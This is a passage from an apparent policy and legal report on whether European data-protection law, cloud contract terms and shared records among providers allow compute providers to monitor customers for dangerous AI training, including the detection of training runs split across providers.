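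## European law on data protection and general monitoring

In American law, much depends on whether the government directed a search. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data even when no official has asked it to do so, so a check that is lawful for an American provider to run in Virginia can be unlawful in Frankfurt.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It binds companies established in the EU wherever their computers are, and companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU.

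### When a provider stops following instructions

The GDPR treats a company that handles personal data as either a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a hospital keeps patient letters on rented machines, the hospital is the controller and the compute provider is its processor. Under Article 28, the provider may process the letters only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

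Guidelines from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, let a processor choose suitable technical means, such as how to encrypt a disk. A processor that sets its own purposes for the data infringes the GDPR, and regulators then treat it as the controller for that processing and may penalise it. A provider that searched the patient letters for signs of weapons research would be setting its own purpose, because the hospital didn't hire it to do that.

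Whether a cloud provider is a controller or a processor depends on the particular use of data, and a contract can't assign the role artificially, as an article in the National Law Review explained when the guidelines were still a draft. The same provider is usually a controller for its billing records and a processor for its customers' files. A customer can also allow the provider to use some data for the provider's own purposes, such as protecting its network. The provider then becomes a controller for that use without going against the customer's instructions, but it needs its own legal basis.

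Content checks on managed model services are close to the boundary between processing data for a customer and acting as a controller. A provider can write the checks into the customer's instructions and argue that it remains a processor. This argument is convincing when the customer is a bank that wants to catch employees misusing its account. It is less convincing if every customer has to accept the checks, the provider decides what to look for, and the main beneficiary is the provider or the public. A regulator could then decide that the provider sets the purpose and is therefore a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor.

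### Which legal basis could support monitoring

The GDPR offers six legal bases for processing personal data, and most of them are a poor fit here. The hospital can't consent on behalf of its patients. The contract basis covers only contracts with the person whose data is processed, and the patients have no contract with the provider. The vital interests basis suits emergencies, and the public task basis suits public bodies. That leaves legal obligations and legitimate interests.

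A legal obligation can justify processing personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American statute doesn't qualify. European law requires cloud providers to manage risks to their own networks, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, but it doesn't require them to look for dangerous AI work.

To rely on legitimate interests, a provider must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble lists network security as a legitimate interest, which supports checking whether rented machines are attacking others but gives much weaker support to searching for training runs that pose no threat to the provider.

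The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this basis further in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent or prosecute crimes, because that is unrelated to its business, though a legal obligation could justify the sharing. The GDPR's preamble accepts that a company may report possible crimes in individual cases. On a fair reading of the judgment and the preamble, a provider may report a crime it comes across, but may build a system to find crimes for the police only if a law provides for it.

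Processing sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or political opinions, requires an additional exception, and legitimate interests don't qualify. In the same judgment, the Court held that if a company collects a set of data together and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. A month of prompts to a general chatbot will certainly contain such items. The exception most likely to fit is "substantial public interest", which again requires a basis in EU or national law.

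| Data | Provider's usual role | Most plausible basis for monitoring | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's total chip-hours or FLOP | Neither, since the total isn't personal data | None needed | Confidentiality duties outside the GDPR |
| Names of owners and signatories; activity logs of individual employees | Controller | Legitimate interests | Collecting no more than the check needs |
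| Logs of prompts and outputs | Processor, or controller if it sets the purpose | The customer's own basis, or legitimate interests for narrow checks | Sensitive data |
| Training data on rented machines | Processor | Hardly any without a specific law | Many people who have no dealings with the provider |

The GDPR allows data to be reused for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or a law permits it. Investigating a stolen account is close to the original reason for keeping login records, but profiling an engineer's research interests is not.

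### People and companies

Heim and colleagues point out that the GDPR protects natural persons and usually puts fewer constraints on data about companies. Since frontier AI involves only a few corporate customers, they expect this to simplify the legal position. They are right about compute accounting. A record that a Munich car maker used 2,000 H100s for six weeks is not personal data, though a log of when one of its engineers started each job is.

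KYC files fall partly under the GDPR because they contain personal data about shareholders and directors. Checking ownership has become harder in Europe since 2022, when the Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of beneficial owners. A compute provider may now have to show a legitimate interest before consulting one.

The distinction between people and companies helps less once a scheme inspects the contents of a workload, because companies' workloads can contain personal data. For example, a bank trains its fraud model on customers' payments, and a retailer's chatbot stores complaints from the public. Measuring the power drawn by the bank's job reveals nothing about the bank's customers, but a provider that opens the training data may be handling the records of millions of people. As a controller, it would in principle have to tell them so, unless that were impossible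 or took disproportionate effort.

Some of these rules may change under the "data omnibus", a package of amendments going through the EU's institutions. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), they would keep the definition of personal data formally unchanged but add rules for data in which codes replace names. They would also let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, subject to a right to object. The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, with negotiations to follow. If the training provision is adopted, it could help a provider that wants to train a misuse classifier on prompts, although a processor would still need its customer's permission to use them.

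### The ban on general monitoring duties

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 prohibits any general legal obligation for online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity.

Intermediaries include hosting services, which store information at a customer's request, and the DSA's preamble gives cloud computing as an example. The ban therefore very probably covers an infrastructure service that holds a customer's code, training data and weights. It probably doesn't cover a landlord who supplies only space and power, since the landlord stores no information for the tenant. Managed model services are a harder case because they store prompts, as a host would, but their models also produce new text.

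How far the ban goes depends on what the law would require:

- A duty to scan every customer's training data for weapons research would be a clear breach.
- A duty to report every customer with more than 10,000 chips would probably be allowed, because the provider would use its own business records and would not be looking for anything illegal.
- A duty to classify all workloads in order to find unlicensed training runs is doubtful. Power readings are not information that a customer stores, but the provider would be searching for illegal activity.

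Article 8 does not stop a provider from monitoring by choice. Under Article 7, a provider that investigates illegal content voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection from liability for that reason alone. Courts and authorities can also order a provider to act in a specific case, for instance to remove a particular illegal file.

Article 18 of the DSA also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. American law permits such reports but doesn't require them. If staff at a provider in Dublin came across plans for a nerve-agent attack, the provider would have to report them under Article 18, and this legal obligation would give it a lawful basis under the GDPR for sharing any personal data in the report. But as with the American duty to report child-abuse material,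 a provider can avoid this one by not looking for such information.

Article 8 is ordinary legislation, so the EU could make an exception to it, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply. Since *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. It allows such laws only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. A duty to monitor only the few companies that rent tens of thousands of chips would be much easier to defend than a duty to monitor every account.

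### Confidential communications and the child-abuse exception

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications more strictly than the GDPR does. Nobody except the users may listen to, store or otherwise monitor a communication, or the traffic data about it, without the users' consent or specific authority in law. The directive has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis for processing personal data.

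The ePrivacy Directive applies to public communication services, which since December 2020 have included messaging, internet telephony and web-based email. Renting out GPUs is not such a service. A conversation with a chatbot probably isn't a protected communication between people, because one side is a machine. But if a tenant runs a messaging app on rented machines, the provider has no more right than anyone else to read the messages of the app's users.

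Several messaging and email companies were already scanning for child sexual abuse material when the directive was extended to them. The GDPR alone could no longer justify the scanning, so the EU passed a temporary exception in 2021. It expired on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the member states couldn't agree on an extension. Parliament voted for a narrower version on 9 July. Amending the member states' text required an absolute majority of 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The member states accepted the result on 23 July, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records. The exception now runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Talks on a permanent law continue.

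The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) sets out the conditions for scanning. Scanning is voluntary, and the law excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Before scanning, a provider normally has to assess the risks to privacy and consult its data protection authority. A person must confirm anything not already known to be illegal before the provider reports it. The provider must tell users about the scanning, let them complain, publish its error rates, and delete stored data within 12 months. It still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, because the exception lifts only the ePrivacy ban.

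This is a discouraging precedent for AI monitoring. The legal exception lapsed for more than three months, even though few crimes have as much political support for detection and known images are easy to match. The conditions for scanning text are harder to meet, because a scanner may detect patterns that point to abuse but must not be able to work out the substance of a message. A classifier that detects requests for help with a pathogen would have difficulty meeting that condition, since it has to interpret the request. The rule doesn't apply to chatbots, but a legislature writing a similar exception for AI services would probably start from its wording.

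### What the AI Act asks, and of whom

In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Renting out machines does not by itself make a compute provider a provider in this sense. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to AI providers that place their models or systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are established.

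Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For such a model, the developer must also test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can demand documents from the developer and examine the model, but the AI Act does not give cloud providers a general duty to monitor their customers or count their FLOP.

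The first amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of duties for high-risk systems as the most consequential change. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office also became the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. Neither change gives compute providers a supervisory role.

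Another amendment does encourage monitoring on managed services. From December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban also covers systems that were not designed for this if the result is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists content classifiers and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. For companies that keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, it adds ways of tracking and reporting misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". A cloud company that offers its own image generator therefore has a new reason to check prompts for this material, but not to inspect what tenants do on rented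 machines.

### American orders and European data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, including in Europe, in response to a valid warrant, court order or subpoena. It does not allow officials to search European data centres at will, nor does it require providers to report their customers.

Two European laws limit the effect of such orders. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data is not automatically enforceable in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, the provider needs a legal basis for the disclosure and one of the GDPR's grounds for sending data abroad.

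Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if the transfer would conflict with EU or national law, for example by exposing trade secrets. If no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign demand only if the demand is reasoned, proportionate and specific (for instance, because it concerns particular suspects or offences) and a court can review it. Even then, the provider must hand over as little data as possible. In cloud monitoring, Article 32 therefore gives companies some protection for data that the GDPR does not cover.

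European orders for data can also conflict with American law. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let prosecutors in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, including content held by American companies. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids those companies to give content to foreign governments.

European customers have responded by asking for "sovereign clouds", whose providers promise to keep the data and control over it in Europe. Some belong to European companies. Others, such as AWS's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, are run by separate local companies with an American owner. Separate companies and local staff make an American order harder to carry out, but American authorities may still be able to obtain the data. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that data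 on French citizens would never go to American authorities without French consent.

Heim and colleagues expect compulsory reporting to make customers more suspicious of providers from countries that adopt it. They cite two reasons for mistrust: American orders in 2022 for access to between 42,000 and 43,996 Microsoft accounts, and a Chinese law that obliges companies to assist intelligence services. Confidential computing could help, because a provider can't hand over data it can't read. A European customer could also avoid a reporting duty that applied only to American companies by switching to a European provider. The customer might still face some American rules, since the European provider probably still needs Nvidia's chips and the United States can attach conditions to their export.

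### A French developer in Frankfurt

Suppose Congress revives the training reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and extends them to American providers' foreign subsidiaries. A French AI company rents 40,000 H100s in Frankfurt from the Irish subsidiary of an American provider. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough to trigger a report. The report must include the company's name, the total computation it used, its owners' passport details and a description of the training data.

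The GDPR doesn't protect a corporate customer's name or computing total. The Data Act might, if the total is a trade secret or the contract makes it confidential. A standing duty to report every large run would probably fail the Act's requirement that an order be specific, because it isn't tied to a particular suspect or offence. The provider could avoid most of this conflict by getting the customer's agreement before the run begins. Article 32 of the Act covers data held in the EU, so it offers little protection if the provider's American parent already keeps billing records in the United States for ordinary business reasons.

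The owners' details are personal data. The American duty is not a legal obligation under the GDPR, so the Irish subsidiary would have to argue that its interest in avoiding American penalties outweighs the owners' privacy. That argument might work for names but is harder to make for passport numbers. The subsidiary would also need a legal ground for the transfer. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework allows transfers to American companies that have joined it, but does not cover transfers to the Commerce Department. The framework may also be struck down, as the Court of Justice did with both of its predecessors. A lower EU court upheld the current version in September 2025, but the challenger appealed. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to 4% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

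The provider should not inspect the training data in order to describe them. It would become a controller for any personal data they contained, and no European law would support the search. It could ask the French company for a description and pass that on with the company's consent, but it could not confirm that the description was accurate.

Heim and colleagues suggest a way around much of this conflict. The provider would report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would share agreed information with the US government. In this case, the Irish subsidiary would report to the French government under a French or EU law, which would create the legal obligation that the American statute can't. No such law exists, and France would have to be willing to share information about one of its leading AI companies.

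The EU should learn about the run anyway, because the run is far above 10²⁵ FLOP and the French company must notify the Commission if it plans to release the model in Europe. The Commission would then have the developer's compute figure but nothing from the provider to check it against. A European reporting law could require the provider to report its own figure, but the United States would receive only what Europe had agreed to share.

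## What cloud contracts allow

In the United States, a customer's consent settles many questions about monitoring and disclosure. In Europe, a provider that acts as a processor has to follow its customer's instructions. Customers give this consent and these instructions mainly through the contract, so much of what a provider may do depends on the contract's wording.

A cloud contract usually consists of several documents. The main agreement covers suspension, termination and liability. Service terms cover particular products, an acceptable use policy lists banned uses, and a data processing agreement sets out how the provider handles personal data, as the GDPR requires. The largest customers negotiate their own main agreement and sign an order form for each block of machines.

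These documents can conflict, so it matters which one prevails. In its acceptable use policy, AWS reserves the right to investigate any suspected violation. But in its main agreement, which prevails over the policy, AWS promises not to open customers' content except to run the service or obey the law. AWS would have to put a new right to inspect content in its service terms, which prevail over the main agreement. Under Microsoft's general terms for its cloud products (*For Online Services*), the data protection addendum prevails over everything else in the customer's licence.

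### Standard terms

The table compares the terms that ordinary customers of four cloud providers accept. Besides the documents above, it draws on the AWS service terms, Google's acceptable use policy and *Project suspension guidelines*, and CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* and *Acceptable Use Policy*.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Illegal activity, serious harm, attacks on computers, spam, cryptocurrency mining | Unlawful use, violating others' rights, attacks, malware, cryptocurrency mining, stealing model weights | Illegal activity, terrorism and violence, malware, unauthorised access, spam | An open-ended list; CoreWeave decides what falls within it |
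| Access to customer data | To run the service or obey the law | Under the data protection addendum; automated classifiers on AI services | As the customer instructs; abuse checks on managed models | Whatever CoreWeave reasonably believes it needs to investigate a violation |
| Information the customer must supply | Materials related to its content, on reasonable request, to check compliance | Data showing that Microsoft's software is properly licensed | None in the acceptable use policy | Accurate payment details |
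| Suspension | For a security risk, possible liability, suspected fraud or material breach | Only as far as reasonably necessary | For a breach of policy; running workloads shut down | Immediately, for a material violation on reserved machines |
| Notice | Immediate suspension on notice; two business days to remove prohibited content, or none if it is illegal or threatens the service | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once | Email to the project's owners | Written notice to cancel an order |

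CoreWeave has the broadest rights on paper. It may read and disclose "any information" to enforce its terms or protect the public. But it also promises to use customers' data only in line with its *Privacy Policy*, which doesn't cover data that CoreWeave merely processes for customers. A customer could therefore argue that CoreWeave has no clear right to open the customer's files.

AWS has a right that is more useful for monitoring. To check compliance, it can ask customers for information about their content without opening the content. If a provider's measurements suggested an undeclared training run, it could use such a clause to demand an explanation. The customer might lie, but a false answer would be a breach that is easier to prove than the original breach.

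American law lets a provider voluntarily report life-threatening emergencies, but AWS promises customers that it will disclose their content only to comply with the law or a binding order. AWS would therefore arguably breach its contract if it volunteered a customer's plan for a nerve-agent attack. No customer is likely to sue over that, but a provider's lawyers might hesitate in a less obvious case.

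These terms cover usage metadata in much less detail than content. AWS may use information about how customers use its services to improve those services, but it promises not to use an identifiable customer's usage data to compete with that customer. It doesn't count resource names, tags and access rules as content. None of these provisions clearly allows or forbids using the data to look for dangerous AI work.

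Providers differ in how quickly they could add a monitoring clause. AWS can change its standard agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect at once. Microsoft keeps its terms fixed for the length of a subscription, except for new features. According to Microsoft's Azure terms, a pay-as-you-go subscription lasts for one billing period and a reservation for up to three years. A new clause would therefore reach some Azure customers almost immediately but not reach others until 2029.

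### What large customers negotiate away

On managed model services, well-known customers can often get exemptions from log retention or human review, for example through Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring. Contracts for large numbers of rented machines are usually secret, but CoreWeave is a listed company and has filed two with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These are its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from later that year.

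| | CoreWeave's standard terms | Meta's contract | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading customer data | To investigate violations, among other purposes | To provide the service or obey the law | Only to obey the law or a binding demand, after telling OpenAI |
| Collecting usage metadata | No specific limit | For any internal purpose, if the data don't identify Meta | Only for performance, capacity, security and support |
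| Suspension | Immediately, for a material violation | Emergency maintenance, network security, government demands, late payment | Legal orders, binding demands from regulators, agreed outages, events beyond CoreWeave's control, non-payment |
| Response to a banned use | May cancel the order | May terminate if Meta doesn't correct the breach | May claim compensation for third parties' claims, but may not terminate |

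OpenAI conceded very little to CoreWeave in its contract. Under CoreWeave's standard terms and its contract with Meta, CoreWeave has no obligation to assess customer data for legal problems. The same sentence in the OpenAI contract says CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to do so. CoreWeave also agreed to a zero data retention policy.

The contracts also restrict metadata, which proposals for cloud monitoring usually treat as the easy part. CoreWeave may record how much of its capacity OpenAI uses, which is enough for rough compute accounting, but the records must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. A classifier result showing that OpenAI had begun training a new model would probably break that rule. The Meta contract is looser, but read literally, it bars CoreWeave from attaching Meta's name to its findings, which a monitoring scheme would require.

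If OpenAI used the machines unlawfully or broke the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy would be to make OpenAI cover the cost of resulting claims by third parties. The usual limit on damages doesn't apply to those claims, so OpenAI still has a financial reason to comply. But CoreWeave can use this remedy only after someone has suffered harm, traced it to OpenAI and sued CoreWeave.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to want such terms. A CoreWeave employee could steal model weights that were very expensive to produce, and a mistaken suspension could cut off millions of users. The contracts show what a powerful customer can obtain, but two contracts from one provider are too few to establish how common such terms are, especially since Meta accepted much more than OpenAI did.

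### Why providers ban uses they can't detect

All four providers ban unlawful use, but none promises to look for it. A ban is easy to write and makes the customer responsible for what happens on the machines. It also supports a claim for compensation and usually gives the provider grounds to end the contract if it learns of a violation from the police, a journalist or another customer. A right to inspect would take staff time to exercise and would frighten customers who store trade secrets.

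Some bans are easier to enforce because the provider already has the information it needs to detect violations. AWS and Microsoft both forbid cryptocurrency mining, which has a recognisable pattern of computation. Microsoft also bars police departments in the United States from using its facial recognition services, and it can enforce much of that ban by checking who the customer is. Bans on designing weapons or spying on civilians are harder to enforce because they depend on the content and purpose of the work, which an infrastructure provider has usually promised not to examine.

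Contracts for managed services are being updated to cover monitoring that providers already do. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* records an update on 1 May 2026 that allows Microsoft to run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect violations, and to limit a customer's access if it has a reasonable basis to believe a violation has occurred. The clause doesn't cover software that a customer runs on a rented Azure machine.

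### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In 2025, Microsoft had to enforce a ban without opening the customer's data. On 6 August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that an Israeli military intelligence agency was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Reuters later summarised their investigation in Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* names the agency as Unit 8200, which is responsible for signals intelligence.

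In May, after an earlier review of the military's use of its technology, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence to date that Azure or its AI had been used to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August it announced a formal review of the new allegations by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. It also said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. The acceptable use policy in Microsoft's July 2026 terms doesn't mention surveillance. The closest provisions are its bans on unlawful use and on violating the rights of others, so whether the policy prohibits such storage depends largely on how Microsoft interprets them.

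Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open any of the Israeli Ministry of Defense's content, because Microsoft doesn't do so in this type of investigation. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including information on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

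Microsoft then disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but did not end its whole relationship with the ministry. Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region would continue. Microsoft could disable some services and keep others because it sold them under separate subscriptions. A provider that rents a customer a single large cluster might have to suspend all of the customer's service or none of it.

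A provider can evidently act on business records alone, but those records would be very unlikely to have started this case. A large storage bill in the Netherlands looks like thousands of others, and this one became significant only because journalists had explained what the data were. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments were promises rather than technical barriers, but Microsoft kept them even while investigating a serious allegation.

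Enforcing a ban this way was also slow, with fifty days between the article and the announcement. The Guardian reported in September, citing sources, that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use AWS instead. If that is right, Microsoft ended its own involvement without stopping the surveillance. Few misuses of AI will have sources willing to describe them to a newspaper, so a provider can't rely on outside reports to find most of them.

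### Clauses a monitoring scheme would need

A scheme could fill many of these gaps with a few extra clauses. In the most basic one, the customer would consent to the provider using metadata for a defined purpose. The provider might be allowed to record the number and type of chips, hours, power draw and volume of network traffic, keep the records for a year, and use them to estimate total computation and distinguish training from inference. This would remove the uncertainty in the standard terms without covering customer content. Customers could reasonably object that the timing and size of a training run are valuable secrets. They may be particularly reluctant to reveal them to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which develop their own models. The clause should therefore bar the provider's AI teams and sales staff from seeing the records.

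The contract should also set out when the provider may ask for more information. One possible trigger is a week-long mismatch between the customer's declaration and the provider's measurements. The customer would then have five working days to explain it, and an independent auditor could inspect the workload if the explanation failed. Fixed triggers protect customers from speculative requests, but a dishonest customer could use them to stay just below the thresholds. The contract could describe the kinds of trigger and leave the precise thresholds in a confidential document that the auditor checks.

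At present, audit rights mostly allow customers to audit providers. Under the GDPR, for example, a processor must let its customer check how it handles personal data. Providers seldom have a right to send auditors to customers. An auditor's visit would also cost money and take up the time of the customer's engineers. If the provider paid for visits that found nothing, it would have a reason to avoid ordering unnecessary ones.

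By agreeing to a clause on disclosure to regulators, a customer would give the consent that American law requires for many voluntary reports. The clause should name the agency and the facts that the provider may report, such as the customer's identity and total computation, and require the provider to tell the customer about any report unless the law forbids it. A vague permission to share information "with the authorities" would be easier to draft, but customers would be less likely to accept it, especially in Europe. Even under a precise clause, the customer can't consent on behalf of people whose data it holds.

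Resellers need a separate clause because a provider can hold a customer responsible for its end users without knowing who they are. AWS and Azure forbid customers to resell their services under the standard terms, though customers may build products on them for others to use. AWS treats whatever a customer lets its end users do as the customer's own actions, and requires the customer to suspend any end user it knows to be in violation. A flow-down clause would also require a reseller to carry out the same identity checks and measurements as the provider, keep the results, and impose the same duty on any reseller below it. Resellers could keep their customer lists from the provider by depositing the names with an auditor, who would release them only after a trigger, but the provider then couldn't notice that one customer was buying through several resellers.

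Customers also need a quick way to challenge a suspension. AWS sends most disputes with American customers to binding arbitration, which is of little use to a company whose training run has just stopped. A contract could promise a decision within two days by a senior employee who wasn't involved in the suspension, and a review by an outside expert if the customer still disagrees. If customers could keep working during an appeal, though, a dangerous one would gain time. The contract could let work continue in ordinary disputes but not when the provider suspects preparation for a serious attack.

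Finally, the parties have to decide who pays for a mistake. Suppose a provider wrongly suspends a customer that rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. A week's rent is $3.36 million, and the customer may lose far more if the suspension delays a product. Under the standard AWS agreement, AWS may still bill for the period of suspension and accepts no liability for lost profits or for its services being unavailable. In the EU, that exclusion doesn't cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI puts much more of the risk on the provider. A suspension outside the agreed grounds would be a breach, and if CoreWeave wrongly disclosed confidential information, the usual limit on damages wouldn't apply.

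Neither approach suits a monitoring scheme. A provider that pays nothing for mistakes has little reason to check an alarm carefully, while one that faces unlimited claims will ignore all but the most certain alarms. Under a fair compromise, the provider would refund the rent and add the lost days to the contract after an honest mistake, and pay full damages only if it acted recklessly or in bad faith. The customer would still bear most of the losses from a delayed product, but might accept this if the same clause applied to its competitors.

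### Who would agree to this

If only one provider adopted these clauses, it would probably lose business, because monitoring makes a provider less attractive to lawful customers with valuable secrets as well as to the few with something to hide. Customers on standard terms can leave fairly easily. Under the EU's Data Act, providers can't require more than two months' notice from a cloud customer who wants to switch, and from January 2027 they can't charge for switching. AWS has added terms on switching for European and British customers. A company that has reserved thousands of chips can't move so quickly, but it can compare contracts before it signs.

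Providers also have commercial reasons to monitor. A bank might prefer a provider that could detect a thief using the bank's account. Insurers, lenders and governments could require monitoring from the companies they deal with, and good records would help a provider defend itself under the export rules. These benefits seem more likely to support identity checks and compute accounting than content inspection.

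Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Each would be monitoring one of its largest customers, whose success also increases the value of its investment. OpenAI, a CoreWeave customer, became a CoreWeave shareholder when it received $350 million of stock as part of their first deal in 2025. A provider might overlook a warning about a company in which it has a stake, or be too quick to suspend one of that company's rivals. Separate compliance staff would help, but an auditor who reports to someone outside the provider would be a better safeguard.

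Payment terms can strengthen or weaken these incentives. If CoreWeave terminates its contract with Meta because Meta has failed to correct a breach, Meta must pay all the remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earns by renting or selling the reserved machines to someone else. On paper, CoreWeave could therefore enforce its terms without losing years of income, but it would still have to sue one of its largest customers for the money, and other customers would notice.

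Long contracts also delay any change. CoreWeave can't add a monitoring clause to its agreement with OpenAI by posting new terms on its website, and it needs OpenAI's consent to change the technical specifications of the service. But developers keep ordering more chips, and each large order gives the provider a chance to negotiate. In the OpenAI agreement, an order form overrides the main contract if the two conflict, so the companies could add monitoring terms for a new cluster without renegotiating the main contract. OpenAI would have to want the chips enough to accept the terms, which is most likely when chips are scarce.

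### When a legal mandate would help

A law that applied to every provider would solve the competitive problem within its territory, because no provider there could win customers by promising not to monitor. It would also take effect without waiting for existing contracts to expire. Even the OpenAI agreement lets CoreWeave open data when the law requires it and suspend the service on a "legally binding demand" from a regulator with authority over it. The clause on metadata has no such exception, but a private contract can't override a statute.

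The demand would have to be binding, however. A voluntary code or an informal request from an official wouldn't permit CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI. Standard terms give providers more freedom. For example, AWS may terminate an ordinary customer's agreement immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A scheme based on voluntary cooperation could therefore reach small customers but miss the frontier developers it was designed for.

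A mandate would be less effective against customers that can move to a foreign provider or run AI on their own machines. It also couldn't remove the constitutional and data protection limits on searching content.

A mandate would not remove the conflicts of interest either. If the law requires a provider to report every customer above a fixed amount of computation, the provider has little discretion, and a regulator can check the report against invoices and chip purchases. A duty to report "suspicious" work gives the provider much more room to favour a company it has invested in. The provider could investigate a warning half-heartedly, accept a weak explanation and still appear to have complied.

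## Sharing information between providers

Suppose a law requires a report on every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a customer divides a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among four providers. Each provider records 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and correctly files no report. Only someone who adds up the four records can see that the run was three times the threshold, and nobody does this today. Ansari notes that each provider collects metadata only within its own business. The export rule's test for linked data centres doesn't give separate operators information about each other's customers.

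A quarter of such a run is an unremarkable order, since about 2,400 H100s could complete it in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Large customers also use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price and the shortage of chips. OpenAI, for example, rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS. A scheme therefore can't treat the use of several providers as suspicious in itself.

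### Whether pooled records would reveal a split run

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, an analysis they first presented in 2025, call this problem "compute structuring". The name comes from banking, where criminals break up large transactions to stay below a reporting limit. They conclude that providers could probably detect it, given five assumptions:

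- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record hardware, hours, network traffic and similar metadata without reading content.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large workloads to one another or to a central body, perhaps using customer codes instead of names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. If detection forces it to take three years or more, the method has succeeded, because the frontier will have moved on.

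In the first step of their method, the provider roughly sorts workloads by comparing each one's total computation, speed and bandwidth between machines with a threshold for each. A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. A workload that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training". For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest setting the threshold for total computation at 10²⁴, a hundred times lower, so that the sort also catches parts of a larger run.

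The method then adds up one customer's flagged workloads that ran one after another. It does the same for workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and for combinations of the two. If a total or its average speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

Seferis and Fist argue for this method but did not test it on real or simulated records. One of their better arguments is that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computation the run needs. The coarse sort therefore doesn't depend on a precise classifier, but it will flag a great many harmless jobs, which the inspector then has to rule out. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* argues that the defence fails if hosts can't reliably recognise training on their own machines.

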